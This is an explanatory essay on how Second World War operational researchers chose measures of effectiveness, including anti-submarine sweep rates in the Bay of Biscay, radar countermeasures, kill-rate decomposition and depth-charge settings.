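# Choosing measures of effectiveness in Second World War operational research

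## What a measure of effectiveness was, and who chose it

Operational research, which Americans usually call operations research, is the scientific study of military operations to give commanders a quantitative basis for decisions. It developed in Britain just before the Second World War, when small teams of scientists worked out how the Royal Air Force (RAF) could use its new radar stations to direct fighters. During the war it spread to bombing, anti-aircraft gunnery, anti-submarine patrols and the protection of merchant shipping. In each field, researchers had to decide early on which number would show whether an operation was working, and they called that number a measure of effectiveness. The choice was rarely obvious, and it often determined which orders the researchers recommended, because two reasonable numbers from the same records could support opposite orders.

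### Scientists at headquarters

In *Studies of War* (1962), the physicist Patrick Blackett says he was responsible in turn for the research groups at Anti-Aircraft Command, which controlled the guns defending Britain, at Coastal Command, which flew the RAF's patrols over the sea, and at the Admiralty, the Royal Navy's headquarters. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), he formed the anti-aircraft group in September 1940, became scientific adviser at Coastal Command in March 1941 and set up the Admiralty's department in January 1942. The US Navy started its own group in 1942 to study German U-boats, partly because of a paper by Blackett. By the end of March 1945, the RAF's commands employed 200 scientific officers on operational research.

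Blackett's 1941 note "Scientists at the Operational Level", which the Air Ministry reprinted, explains why the scientists had to work at headquarters. They needed signals, track charts and combat reports as evidence. These papers were secret, so they stayed in the operations rooms and did not reach the establishments that designed the weapons. Blackett thought that just collecting the figures was enormously important, because operational staffs quite often did not know what their own forces were achieving.

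Asking experienced men was no substitute for measurement. Morse and Kimball warned in *Methods of Operations Research* (1951) that people remember exciting events and forget the others, so the recollections of even a few dozen veterans are a very shaky foundation for a study. Both men had belonged to the US Navy group, and their book, which grew out of its work, is the fullest contemporary account of how its members chose and used their measures.

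### Why a count needs a denominator

A measure of effectiveness is a number chosen to show how far an operation achieves its purpose. A proxy is an easily counted quantity that stands in for the result wanted. If the purpose is to bring food across the Atlantic, the number of U-boats that aircraft sight is a proxy. Most wartime measures were proxies to some degree, since nobody could tell from a squadron's log how much an operation had shortened the war.

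A bare count has a further weakness: it mixes how well a unit performed with how much it did. The remedy is a denominator, the quantity by which the analyst divides the count, such as hours flown, rounds fired or ships sailed. Morse and Kimball give figures for three months of anti-submarine flying, in which a contact is one detection of an enemy vessel:

| Month | Hours flown | Contacts | Hours per contact |
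|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,600 | 5 | 520 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 6 | 583 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 6 | 667 |

The number of contacts rose slightly, but the crews flew over a quarter more hours per contact in the third month than in the first. Morse and Kimball ran a statistical test and concluded that this apparent decline in the contact rate could very well be chance. Had the true rate stayed constant at one contact in about 595 hours, the crews would have made on average 4.4, 5.9 and 6.7 contacts in the three months, close to the actual numbers.

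Blackett posed the same difficulty as a puzzle in his 1941 note. A technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but operations over some period yield two successes for A and four for B. Is B really the better weapon? The puzzle omits how often crews used each weapon, which is the first thing needed to compare their success rates. If crews used both equally and A really is 50 per cent better, each success has a 60 per cent chance of being A's. A would still have two or fewer of the six successes about 18 per cent of the time, so these results don't justify scrapping it.

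Analysts could also choose among several denominators. Dividing by hours flown or rounds fired gives the return on effort, which a commander short of aircraft or shells wants to know. Dividing losses by ships sailed gives the risk to each ship. Morse and Kimball report that analysts saw the advantage of large convoys only when they looked at losses as a share of all ships crossing, instead of losses per attack.

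### Rough constants and the hemibel

Once analysts had a suitable ratio, Morse and Kimball advised them to strip away detail until they had a few very approximate "constants of the operation", such as hours per contact or rounds per aircraft. The next step was to calculate, where possible, the best value the equipment could give in theory and compare it with the actual value. A wide gap meant that something was going wrong. To find the cause, the analyst sorted the records roughly by crew, equipment and tactics and looked for a group whose figure differed greatly from the rest.

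Morse and Kimball measured the gap between the theoretical and actual values in hemibels. A bel is a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale, so a hemibel, half a bel, is a factor of √10, or roughly three. If the ratio of the theoretical value to the actual one is *r*, the gap is 2 log₁₀ *r* hemibels. An operation that yields 4 where 40 is possible falls short by two hemibels, and one that yields 20 falls short by 0.6. If the actual value was within one hemibel of the theoretical one, they thought it extremely unlikely that tinkering with details would produce a significant gain, and the analyst did better to look elsewhere.

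They even suggested that the constants might be more valuable for being rough. In their experience, successful studies improved operations by factors of three or ten or more, because the usual trouble was a single faulty component, such as badly trained crews or misused equipment. One significant figure is enough to detect a shortfall of that size. The data often did not support greater precision anyway, since some inputs, such as the number of enemy submarines in an area, were estimates good only to a factor of about three. A commander who has to decide this week also gains more from a hasty analysis of incomplete records than from a thorough one next year, and in their judgement the big improvements often came from the first quick survey.

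This rule is useful for deciding where to look first, but less so for deciding which improvements are worth having, as the book's own examples show. In one, soldiers queued to clean their mess kits at four tubs, two for washing and two for rinsing. Washing took three times as long as rinsing, so an analyst proposed using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. In theory the change raised the flow of men by 50 per cent, about a third of a hemibel, yet on most days the queue disappeared altogether. Because delays in a queue build on one another, a modest gain in flow can remove nearly all of the waiting. The change would therefore have seemed minor to someone measuring flow but a complete success to someone measuring waiting. In one of the military cases, a new depth setting for the depth charges that aircraft dropped on submarines improved results by a factor of two, also less than a hemibel,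 without any substantial change in equipment.

Morse and Kimball acknowledged a limit to the sorting step. Once a force has found tactics that work, few crews depart from them, so the records contain only small variations. Analysts could use such records to judge whether a slightly different altitude or spacing would help, but they needed theory, a controlled trial, or long conversations with the crews to learn what an entirely different way of operating would achieve.

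### Why the commander had to help choose

Morse and Kimball firmly separated the analyst's job from the commanding officer's. The analyst works out the quantitative part of a problem and, if possible, points out the other considerations, such as politics, morale and tradition. The officer weighs both and decides. The analyst's report should therefore contain conclusions but usually no recommendations.

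British practice was looser. In a June 1943 paper on the reports of Coastal Command's research section, H. Larnder wanted positive recommendations wherever they applied, especially in drafts. He compared the section's position within the command to that of a court jester, who may say things that would be an offence from anyone else. Even so, the Air Ministry found that senior scientists rarely, if ever, did more than advise. Sir John Slessor, one of the air marshals who praised their work, insisted that "strategy by slide rule" could supplement a commander's training but never replace it, because the commander knew how men react to fear and fatigue. One drawback of this arrangement was that decisions could be made without the scientists. A meeting at which nobody represented Coastal Command's scientists decided to go ahead with a 600-pound bomb as a substitute for the 250-pound depth charge,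 which was almost certainly a mistake, according to the Air Ministry's account.

Choosing a measure of effectiveness is partly a scientific question and partly a question about what the operation is for. Morse and Kimball wanted the analyst to try several measures and ask which one shows most fully how the outcome depends on the things that can be varied, and which one captures the most desirable properties of the outcome. A scientist can answer the first question from the records, which show how much each measure changes when tactics change. Data can't answer the second, because it depends on the operation's purpose. The same measure may not satisfy both criteria. For example, the number of contacts may respond quickly to a change in patrol routes, while the deliveries that the patrols exist to protect depend on many other things.

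They gave the example of a road system, which an engineer could judge by the reduction in accidents, the flow of traffic, or the ratio of the two. Each can be measured, and each could justify a different road. They wrote that the official in charge must help decide. When several measures remain after the analysis and the best plan depends on which one is used, the report has to set out the alternatives clearly enough for him to pick the criterion himself. They called this choice all-important in many cases and had seen it reverse a conclusion. Guns on merchant ships looked worthless when judged by the number of aircraft they shot down, but valuable when judged by the number of ships they saved.

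Scientists needed tact to get an officer to reconsider his measure of effectiveness. Morse and Kimball write that in most new partnerships the commander went through a stage of suspicion and impatience, because he took the scientists' questions about his measures of value as criticism. A few successful studies usually resolved this, but the problem returned when the normal rotation of posts brought in new officers.

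### One campaign, five measures

The choice of measure could affect how the Allies fought the U-boats, which attacked the merchant ships that supplied Britain. The merchant ships' main protection was to sail together in convoys, with warships and aircraft as escorts to drive off attackers. In *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, a reanalysis of the campaign, McCue (1990) lists five measures that the Allies could have used: U-boats sunk, successful Atlantic crossings by merchant ships, merchant ships saved, tons of cargo saved, and tons of cargo delivered to Britain. He argues that each would have led to a different approach.

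He does not work through the differences. An admiral who counts U-boats sunk will send his destroyers out to look for them. If he counts successful crossings, he can improve his figure by sailing more ships, even if the share lost stays the same. Ships saved is harder to calculate, since it requires an estimate of how many would have been lost without protection, and a ship that never leaves harbour counts as safe. If he counts cargo saved, he will assign escorts to full ships bound for Britain ahead of empty ones going back. Cargo delivered also depends on time. A ship that waits two weeks for its convoy makes fewer voyages in a year, so a planner who counts deliveries may accept some extra danger in return for a quicker turnaround.

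McCue interprets a famous First World War dispute in this way. Naval officers disagreed over whether surface warships should escort convoys or hunt submarines. The warships should escort if the aim is to save as many merchant vessels as possible, and hunt if it is to sink as many U-boats as possible. This interpretation is useful but a little too simple, because a supporter of hunting could accept ships saved as the aim and still argue that sinking a U-boat prevents it from sinking more ships. The two sides would then disagree about how many submarines a hunting patrol finds compared with an escort that waits where submarines have to come. McCue gives part of the answer for the Second World War, when almost all the U-boats that Allied forces sank on the high seas were sunk in encounters with convoy escorts, so escorting also did well when measured by U-boats sunk.

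Sinking U-boats was in any case a means to something else. Charles Sternhell and Alan Thorndike, who compiled the US Navy group's anti-submarine studies after the war, wrote that anti-submarine warfare was not an end in itself and served only to keep the ocean usable. McCue extends the point to a ladder of aims, each with a measure to suit it:

| Level | Aim | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Grand strategy | Unconditional surrender | Time until victory in Europe |
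| Strategy | Invade western Europe | Time until the Normandy landings |
| Operation | Keep Britain supplied by sea | Weight of cargo that arrives |
| Tactic | Protect ships in convoy | Enemy losses divided by own losses |
| Tactic | Patrol the Bay of Biscay | Area effectively searched per hour, times the chance of a kill once a U-boat is sighted |

Judging a decision at one level by a measure from another causes trouble. U-boats based in France had to cross the Bay of Biscay, where Allied aircraft searched for them, and the German command at one stage ordered them to stay submerged for as much of the passage as possible. The order reduced the danger to U-boats in the Bay, but submerged boats travelled slowly and had less time left in the Atlantic to attack ships, so it harmed the German campaign as measured by the number of merchant ships sunk. McCue set a version of this problem in an examination,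 asking students to choose a measure and use it to compare German responses to the air patrols. One student chose the rate at which U-boats searched the sea for merchant ships, a measure he had found in a wartime study, but he made no progress because it could not distinguish between the options he was comparing.

Measuring effectiveness by the outcome of the war is also difficult. McCue concedes that one could treat merchant ships as only an input to the war and judge the whole campaign by the date of Germany's surrender. But he would have had to model the land and air fighting of the invasion of Europe, so he settled for merchant ships sunk or saved.

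## Contacts per flying hour and the sweep rate

An aircraft could attack a U-boat only after its crew had found it, and the average anti-submarine plane could fly for hundreds of hours, over six months or more, before its crew sighted anything. Squadrons therefore built up thousands of flying hours but only a handful of contacts, and analysts had to judge from these figures whether the search was going well. Morse and Kimball describe the measure analysts used, the operational sweep rate, which starts from a plain count and corrects it step by step.

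### From a count to an area per hour

Let *C* be the number of contacts that all the aircraft in a region make in a month, and *T* the total hours they spend searching. The number of contacts per hour, *C*/*T*, is good enough for following one region over time. If *C*/*T* changes suddenly while the crews search as before, the enemy has probably changed tactics or the number of craft sent.

It doesn't allow a fair comparison of two regions, because an aircraft takes longer to search a large area as thoroughly as a small one. Multiplying by *A*, the area of the region in square miles, compensates for this. The result still depends on the number of targets, since equally good crews will make twice as many contacts where there are twice as many U-boats. Dividing by *N*, the average number of enemy craft in the region, removes that effect and gives the sweep rate:

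*Q* = *CA* / (*NT*)

In August 1942, RAF crews flew 3,200 hours over the Bay of Biscay, an area of 130,000 square miles. They made 37 sightings, and Allied intelligence put the average number of U-boats there at 5.5. Their sweep rate was 37 × 130,000 / (5.5 × 3,200), or about 270 square miles an hour. They found U-boats as often as they would have if they had seen every U-boat in 270 square miles of sea each flying hour and none outside it.

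None of these corrections removes chance, which was enough to explain the apparent decline in Morse and Kimball's three months of anti-submarine flying. Their chi-squared test squares the gap between each actual count and the count expected at a constant rate, divides the result by the expected count, and adds up these values. The total for those months is about 0.17, and chance alone would produce a larger total more than nine times in ten. Small counts can also make a real change hard to recognise. Crews who average six contacts a month will make two or fewer about one month in sixteen, so even a fall of a hemibel could be due to chance.

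### What the equipment should achieve

If an aircraft flies at speed *v* and its crew detects every target within a distance *R* on either side, they cover a strip 2*R* wide and *v* long each hour, so their theoretical sweep rate is 2*Rv*. Real crews miss some nearby targets and spot some distant ones, so analysts plotted the chance of detection against the distance at which a target passes to one side. The area under that curve, counting both sides, is the sweep width, and half of it is the effective value of *R*. Sternhell and Thorndike applied the method to submarines looking for merchant ships and found an average sweep width of 12 miles for a submarine on the surface and 7 miles for one using its periscope. Their results appear in *Safety of Independent Shipping*, a chapter of the Operations Evaluation Group's *Report No. 51* (1946), the US Navy's statistical review of the anti-submarine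 war in the Atlantic.

Because the formula includes *v*, an hour in a fast aircraft is worth more than an hour in a slow one. C. H. Waddington, in a 1946 passage that McCue quotes, therefore considered miles flown in the operational area, rather than hours, the fundamental measure of effective flying. Some officers objected that if U-boats surfaced at random, a blimp waiting over one spot was as likely to meet one as an aircraft flying around. Waddington answered that this was true only if the crew wanted to see a U-boat break surface, and that to catch U-boats while they stayed on the surface, the crew had to cover distance.

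Morse and Kimball first compared the two rates for submarines hunting merchant ships. A submarine on patrol covered about 200 miles a day and could see a ship 15 to 20 miles away on either side, so it could search 6,000 to 8,000 square miles a day. In two of the three regions they studied, the actual rate was close to this, so the lookouts missed hardly any ships and better training or equipment would have gained little. In the third region, stronger anti-submarine patrols forced the submarines to spend more time submerged. Morse and Kimball suggested moving some of them to a region where a day's patrol was just as productive and less dangerous.

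The aircraft results were much worse. A patrol plane flew at about 150 knots, and in flyable weather a surfaced U-boat was visible at about 10 miles, so the theoretical rate was 2 × 10 × 150 = 3,000 square miles an hour. The actual rate in two regions averaged about 300, a shortfall of two hemibels. Morse and Kimball attributed at least one hemibel, a factor of about three, to U-boats staying underwater. Their evidence came from a single month, May, when U-boats in one region moved closer to shore and stayed longer on the surface to find more ships. The aircraft's sweep rate jumped, and in June the U-boats became cautious again. Morse and Kimball attributed part of the remaining factor of three to poorly practised lookouts. They report that in similar tasks, devoting 10 per cent of the operational effort to carefully planned practice could raise overall effectiveness two to four times.

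The lookouts may deserve less blame than that. Morse and Kimball took *R* to be the full 10 miles of visibility, but McCue points out that an observer is extremely unlikely to sight a submarine that far away. In the chapter *Offensive Search*, Sternhell and Thorndike estimate that a crew at 1,000 feet with 15 miles' visibility has a total sweep width of only 10 miles, and they give a visual sweep rate of 1,250 square miles an hour. A rate of 300 is about a quarter of that, and submergence could explain most of the shortfall.

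Sorting the records by how crews flew could still reveal ways to improve. In the Bay of Biscay in May 1943, when visibility was over 12 miles, crews patrolling above 2,000 feet made 37 sightings per 100 sorties, compared with 22 for crews flying lower. Sternhell and Thorndike checked whether the extra height made the attacks that followed less effective and found no significant evidence that it did.

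### Patrols too close to shore

One of the three regions in Morse and Kimball's study had a great deal of flying but a sweep rate about a third of that in the other two. New squadrons trained there, but experienced squadrons also did badly, and the U-boats were no more wary when attacked than elsewhere. The analysts then sorted one month's flying hours by distance from the coast. Crews had spent three-quarters of their hours in the zone nearest the shore, where they made a tenth as many contacts per hour as in the outermost zone, which received less than 1 per cent of the flying.

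The officers who planned the patrols had not had time to do this analysis. They saw that crews were making many more contacts inshore than far out, but this was only because nearly all the flying was inshore. Morse and Kimball thought the officers might have responded to the raw counts by sending an even larger share of the aircraft inshore. The analysts calculated that moving 2,000 flying hours a month to the outer zone would hardly thin out the inshore patrols and would roughly double the region's contacts, if the U-boats didn't react.

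After the planners spread the flying more evenly, U-boats in the outer zone became warier. The yield there soon fell to about 4 or 5 contacts per thousand flying hours, which was still three times the inshore yield.

Chance may also have contributed to this fall. Morse and Kimball state that an extra 2,000 hours would have multiplied flying in the outer zone by 13, so crews had flown only about 170 hours there. If the inshore yield was about 1.5 contacts per thousand hours and the outer yield was ten times that, the outer figure was based on only two or three contacts. At the inshore rate, crews flying 170 hours would make two or more contacts only about 3 per cent of the time, so the outer zone was probably better, but perhaps by much less than ten times. If that month was lucky, the yield would have dropped afterwards even if the U-boats had not changed their habits.

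Figures from the Moroccan coast support the general pattern with more contacts. In *Offensive Search*, Sternhell and Thorndike calculated how many contacts crews should have made in each 200-mile zone, given the hours flown, the density of U-boats and a sweep width of 5 miles:

| Distance from base (miles) | Expected contacts | Actual contacts | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 83 | 5 | 6% |
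| 200–400 | 58 | 5 | 9% |
| 400–600 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 600–800 | 20 | 6 | 30% |

The expected numbers already allow for where the U-boats were, so a shortage of U-boats near the coast can't by itself explain the poor results there. Sternhell and Thorndike attribute these results to U-boats taking more precautions near Allied airfields than far from them.

Morse and Kimball write that contacts alone could not measure the usefulness of the patrols, and that the other factors favoured inshore flying, so they did not conclude that every aircraft should fly far out. The analysis showed the officer in charge how many contacts he was giving up for those other benefits.

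### The Bay of Biscay in 1942 and 1943

Because U-boats had to keep crossing the Bay of Biscay, the RAF could search the same area month after month. Morse and Kimball plotted the sweep rate there over two years to follow the contest between British radar and German devices for detecting it. McCue recalculated it using the war diary of Karl Dönitz, the admiral who commanded the U-boats, which shows how many were actually present. Applying the formula to his monthly figures gives these results for selected months:

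| Month | Hours flown | Sightings | U-boats present: Allied estimate | U-boats present: Dönitz's diary | Sweep rate: Allied estimate | Sweep rate: Dönitz's diary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1942 | 1,000 | 16 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 320 | 450 |
| Aug 1942 | 3,200 | 37 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 270 | 280 |
| Nov 1942 | 4,600 | 19 | 9 | 8.9 | 60 | 61 |
| Jan 1943 | 3,130 | 10 | 7 | 6.8 | 59 | 61 |
| Mar 1943 | 4,600 | 42 | 8 | 11.5 | 150 | 100 |
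| May 1943 | 5,350 | 98 | 8 | 11.4 | 300 | 210 |
| July 1943 | 8,700 | 81 | 5 | 10.3 | 240 | 120 |
| Aug 1943 | 7,000 | 7 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 87 | 24 |
| Nov 1943 | 7,000 | 7 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 52 | 16 |

At the start of 1942, U-boats in the Bay surfaced mostly at night, while most patrols flew by day. Around June, the RAF began night patrols with Wellington bombers that carried radar and the Leigh Light, a searchlight for the last mile of the approach, where the radar lost its target. The RAF had only about ten of these aircraft, but they frightened U-boat crews into surfacing more by day, so the day patrols also found more U-boats. The Germans responded with Metox, a receiver that picked up the radar's signals and gave a U-boat time to dive. By late autumn the sweep rate had dropped to about a fifth of its summer level.

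In early 1943 the RAF introduced radar with a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, which Metox could not detect, and the sweep rate recovered. The German air force captured one of these sets in March, but the U-boat command took six months to realise that aircraft were using them against submarines. Meanwhile, Dönitz cut back sailings and ordered U-boats to stay submerged as much as possible, and the sweep rate collapsed in August.

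Enemy behaviour alone could cause rises and falls this large in the sweep rate, so they were not necessarily due to the latest device. Sternhell and Thorndike assumed that aircraft with the older radar swept 800 square miles an hour against surfaced U-boats. Morse and Kimball's *N* also includes submerged U-boats, so their rate is roughly 800 times the fraction of time U-boats spent on the surface. A U-boat that spent half its passage surfaced crossed the patrolled part of the Bay in 42 hours, which gives a sweep rate of 400. One that surfaced for only a tenth of the time took 125 hours, which lowers the rate to 80 with no change in the aircraft.

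The sweep rate also exaggerates how much safety the U-boats gained by submerging. Submerging slowed the crossing but cut each U-boat's time on the surface from 21 hours to 13, so its chance of being seen on a given passage fell by less than 40 per cent, while the sweep rate fell by 80 per cent. To measure this risk, Sternhell and Thorndike used sightings as a percentage of U-boat crossings. This averaged 43 per cent from June to September 1942, 13 per cent over the next four months, and 60 per cent from February to July 1943. But the percentage rises with the amount of flying, which the sweep rate corrects for.

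The new radar doesn't fully explain the sightings in the spring of 1943 either. In April, just as the RAF finished installing it, Dönitz ordered U-boats to cross the Bay on the surface by day and fight off aircraft with their guns. Some of May's 98 sightings must have resulted from that order.

### Was it the warning receiver?

RAF crews flew 4,100 hours over the Bay in September 1942 and the same number in October, but their sightings fell from 39 to 18 even though more U-boats were present. Chance would produce a drop this large less than one time in a hundred. Metox was the obvious explanation, but the days were also getting shorter, and U-boats could have changed their habits for other reasons.

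In *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures*, Sternhell and Thorndike looked for the same effect in the Caribbean by comparing aircraft using radar around Trinidad with those flying without it. Between August 1942 and January 1943 the sweep rate fell from 507 to 114 square miles an hour with radar, and from 526 to 97 without it. A radar receiver can't warn a U-boat of an aircraft that isn't using radar, so it doesn't explain a fall that was just as steep without radar. They suspected that Metox worked in the Bay mainly by restoring confidence. Leigh Light attacks had scared U-boat crews into surfacing by day, which was much more dangerous, and once they had Metox they went back to surfacing at night. The receiver would then have caused the fall in the Bay without being very good at detecting radar.

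In 1941 some people suspected that U-boats were listening for radar, so Coastal Command aircraft off Brest switched it off on alternate weeks. They made 3 contacts in 528 hours with radar off and 8 in 541 hours with it on. If radar had made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would have occurred about one time in eight. The trial was too small to prove that radar helped, but it gave no support to the idea that radar was warning U-boats away.

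The suspicion returned in late 1943, when the Allies learned of Naxos, a German receiver for the new wavelength. Several squadrons turned their radar off. Sternhell and Thorndike examined night flying over the Bay from October 1943 to January 1944, when 149 contacts would have been expected based on earlier months. Crews sighted 46 U-boats, and another 65 contacts, probably also U-boats, disappeared from the radar before anyone saw them. Even if Naxos caused the whole 69 per cent shortfall in sightings, crews were still better off with radar on, because it normally swept several times as much sea as the eye.

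### What McCue's re-analysis changes

*N* was the least reliable number in the formula, because the Allies had to infer it from intelligence such as intercepted radio traffic. Morse and Kimball needed it only to within a factor of three, and in 23 of the 25 months that McCue tabulates, the Allied estimate was within that range of the figure from Dönitz's diary. But from February 1943 onwards the Allies underestimated the number of U-boats in the Bay every month, partly because they thought U-boats crossed it faster than they actually did.

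Because of this bias, the Allies overestimated how far the sweep rate had recovered by mid-1943. On Allied estimates, it averaged about 290 both from June to August 1942 and from May to July 1943, which fits Morse and Kimball's statement that it had fully recovered by midsummer. Calculated from the diary, it averaged about 230 in the first summer and 170 in the second. The later collapse was also worse than the Allies could see at the time.

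McCue then asked how much of the pattern was seasonal. Morse and Kimball don't mention the seasons, although both peaks came in the warmer half of the year. He used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series of numbers down into regular waves of different lengths, and found a strong twelve-month wave peaking in May. Ups and downs remained after he removed it, and they generally matched the introduction of new equipment. As a check he tried to predict the sweep rate from the length of the day:

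*Q* = 16 × (hours of daylight) − 42

This explained only 14 per cent of the variation, and the −42 makes no physical sense, because a sweep rate can't be negative. McCue concluded that equipment and tactics mattered as well as the season. He can't say exactly how much, because new British equipment tended to arrive in spring and German countermeasures in autumn, so removing the yearly wave also removes part of their effect.

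McCue also estimated the typical response to an innovation. He gave each innovation the same weight, spread that weight over the months the innovation took to introduce, and calculated how the seasonally adjusted rate moved afterwards. New British radars raised the rate and German countermeasures lowered it, but both effects disappeared within about two months, and the rate then swung back and forth. The German response with the most lasting effect was maximum submergence, which needed no new equipment. The initial movements are believable because they are visible in the raw figures. The later swings are much less certain because McCue estimated 24-month response curves from a series of about the same length, which included only two new British radars.

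McCue bases one of his smaller inferences on a difference that could be due to chance. In January 1942, aircraft without radar achieved a sweep rate of about 470 on the diary's figures, nearly three times February's. In January, but not for the rest of the year, the British could consistently read U-boats' Enigma messages, so McCue suggests that decoded messages told crews where to look. He also suspects that someone inflated the Allied estimate of U-boats present to hide this from the analysts. But the January figure rests on five sightings, and at the average rate for February and March, the chance of five or more was about 9 per cent.

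### A low sweep rate in a narrow strait

The magnetic detector senses the disturbance that a submarine's hull causes in the earth's magnetic field. It was the only device aboard an aircraft that Morse and Kimball credited with finding submerged U-boats, but its range was only perhaps 100 yards to either side when the aircraft flew at 250 feet and the submarine was 250 feet below the surface. At 150 knots, an aircraft could therefore sweep about 15 square miles an hour, between a fiftieth and a hundredth of the rate for radar. With eight U-boats in the Bay of Biscay, a crew would need about 1,100 hours to make one contact. Crews spent thousands of hours searching the North Atlantic with the detector and found nothing.

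U-boats entering the Mediterranean passed through the Strait of Gibraltar submerged in daylight, drifting with the current to reduce noise, and radar couldn't find them. But they all had to cross a short line, so aircraft only had to search the water as it went by. If the line is 8 miles long and the U-boats move at 3 knots, 24 square miles of water cross it each hour. One aircraft can sweep more than half of that, and two can in principle sweep all of it.

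The US Navy squadron VP-63 began such a patrol in February 1944, flying two aircraft at a time. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Lest We Forget* (2002), one of its crews detected U-761 on 24 February and helped to sink it, and the squadron and other units caught U-392 and U-731 in the next two months. Morse and Kimball report that no U-boat attempted the passage for more than six months afterwards.

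During those six months, the patrol made zero contacts per hour. Anyone judging it by contacts would have sent the aircraft elsewhere, and the U-boats might have come back. Ordinary patrols could also drive U-boats away. After the Allied landings in North Africa, U-boats gathered close to the Moroccan coast, where merchant ships were most numerous, until air patrols drove them out to sea. In *Safety of Independent Shipping*, Sternhell and Thorndike estimate that this cut the number of ships the U-boats would find from about 60 a month to 30. A U-boat that stayed but kept submerged searched about 70 square miles an hour instead of 150.

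A lack of contacts doesn't prove that a patrol is deterring U-boats. Around Trinidad, flying increased in late 1942, but the number of ships sunk by U-boats didn't fall until several months later. Sternhell and Thorndike calculated that crews would have needed to fly about 29,000 hours a month to stop U-boats from chasing ships on the surface, and they were flying about 5,000. Sternhell and Thorndike thought it more likely that the U-boats eventually gave up on the area because of the growing opposition.

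Contacts per hour could also be misleading when aircraft had different jobs. Around Trinidad between August 1942 and January 1943, crews following up a recent sighting flew 125 hours per contact, those on routine patrol 342, and those escorting convoys 444. Follow-up searches made contact most often because a U-boat can't travel far in the first few hours after it is sighted. The low rate for convoy escorts didn't mean they were ineffective, because their purpose was to protect ships, and an aircraft that kept U-boats at a distance would make few contacts.

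## Splitting a kill rate into its stages

Making contact was only the first step towards sinking a U-boat. The crew then had to reach it before it got away, and their depth charges had to explode close enough to break its hull. Dividing U-boats sunk by hours flown measures the whole process, but it doesn't show which step is failing. An analyst can find out by writing the same rate as a product of three ratios:

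sinkings per hour = contacts per hour × attacks per contact × sinkings per attack

This is true by definition, because the contacts and attacks cancel out. Splitting the rate is useful because each stage has its own remedy. If there are few contacts, the searching needs to improve. If few contacts lead to attacks, the approach needs to be faster or stealthier, and if few attacks lead to sinkings, the aim or the weapons need to be better.

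### A steady rate that hid two changes

The Bay of Biscay patrols of 1943 show how much an overall rate can hide. According to the Air Ministry, the share of daytime sightings that ended in a sinking rose from 9 per cent to about 20 per cent between May and early August. This percentage combines the last two stages, attacks per contact and sinkings per attack. Taking 9 per cent for May and 20 per cent for July, with the hours and sightings that McCue tabulates, gives these estimates:

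| | May 1943 | July 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours flown | 5,350 | 8,700 |
| Sightings | 98 | 81 |
| Sightings per 1,000 hours | 18.3 | 9.3 |
| Share of sightings ending in a sinking | 9% | 20% |
| U-boats sunk per 1,000 hours | 1.6 | 1.9 |

In July crews found U-boats half as often as in the earlier month but were twice as likely to sink the ones they found. The overall kill rate therefore barely changed, and a commander who looked only at that rate would have missed both changes. Dönitz's diary shows about the same number of U-boats in the Bay in both months, so the weak stage in July was the search. In August, after the U-boats went back to crossing submerged by day, crews made only one sighting per 1,000 hours. Even with a 20 per cent chance of a kill per sighting, they would have needed about 5,000 hours to sink one U-boat.

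These rough estimates imply 25 sinkings in the two months, probably too many, since the Air Ministry counts 28 for the whole period from May to early August, including those by aircraft from Gibraltar and French North Africa. The estimates also don't show whether the improvement came from U-boats staying on the surface to fight, which would have raised the number of attacks per contact, or from more accurate crews, which would have raised the number of sinkings per attack.

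### Being seen first

Coastal Command's research section sorted all sightings up to May 1941 to study what happened between contact and attack. Nearly 40 per cent of the U-boats were already diving when the aircrew first saw them, and another 20 per cent showed only a periscope, so at least 60 per cent had seen the aircraft first. Poor visibility helped the attackers. Nearly 30 per cent of the U-boats still visible when attacked had been found in visibility of less than two miles, far more than the frequency of such weather would explain.

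The section concluded from this that spotting U-boats from further away would produce more sightings but only slightly more attacks, unless the aircraft also became harder to see. The stages of a kill rate can therefore affect one another. If better lookouts increase contacts by half but none of the extra contacts leads to an attack, attacks per contact fall by a third and the kill rate stays the same.

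Camouflage was one way to help crews get closer. A U-boat's lookout sees the underside of an aircraft against the sky. Under cloud, the light reaching the underside from the sea is only about a twentieth as bright as the sky, so even a perfectly white aircraft looks dark, though a black one looks darker. Many of the command's aircraft had matt black undersides until 1941, when the command began painting the undersides and flanks of its anti-submarine aircraft white.

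### Setting the depth charges

In 1941 the weakest stage was the last. The physicist E. J. Williams, who later succeeded Blackett as head of the research section, analysed the attacks made up to that August. Only about 1 per cent had definitely sunk the U-boat, about 2.5 per cent had probably sunk it, and another 15 per cent had caused some damage.

The share of attacks on visible U-boats that succeeded rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944, a gain of more than two hemibels. Improving the approach could not have achieved as much. Even if crews in 1941 had attacked only the 40 per cent of U-boats that were not yet diving when sighted, attacking every U-boat sighted would have multiplied the number of attacks by 2.5, which is less than one hemibel.

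Coastal Command began the war with ordinary bombs, which exploded on the surface and seldom pierced a submarine's pressure hull. In August 1940 it obtained 700 depth charges from the Admiralty, according to the historian Colin Baxter. A depth charge contains a pistol, a device that sets it off at a chosen water pressure. Crews couldn't change the setting just before an attack, so they had to use the same depth setting for every attack.

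Morse and Kimball write that a number of squadrons set their depth charges to explode at 150 feet, presumably because they expected the submarine to be submerged. But a crew could not see a submarine that deep, and an explosion at 150 feet would only shake one near the surface. The next setting was 50 feet, a compromise between officers who wanted deep explosions and those who wanted shallow ones. The argument went on for a year until analysts examined where the submarines had been when the charges fell. In 40 per cent of attacks the submarine was on the surface, and in another 10 per cent part of it was still visible.

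Even 50 feet was too deep for these attacks. The Air Ministry gives the lethal radius of the 250-pound charge, within which it would almost certainly sink a U-boat, as 15 to 20 feet. The hull of a surfaced U-boat reached roughly 15 feet below the waterline, so a charge exploding at 50 feet was about 35 feet beneath the hull, and one exploding at 25 feet was about 10 feet beneath it.

The other half of the attacks were on submarines that had dived, and a 50-foot setting might have been better for these. But choosing a depth to suit the average attack gives too much weight to attacks that will probably fail anyway. A U-boat moving at only 3 knots travels about 150 feet in half a minute, many times the lethal radius, and the attacking crew can't see which way it has turned.

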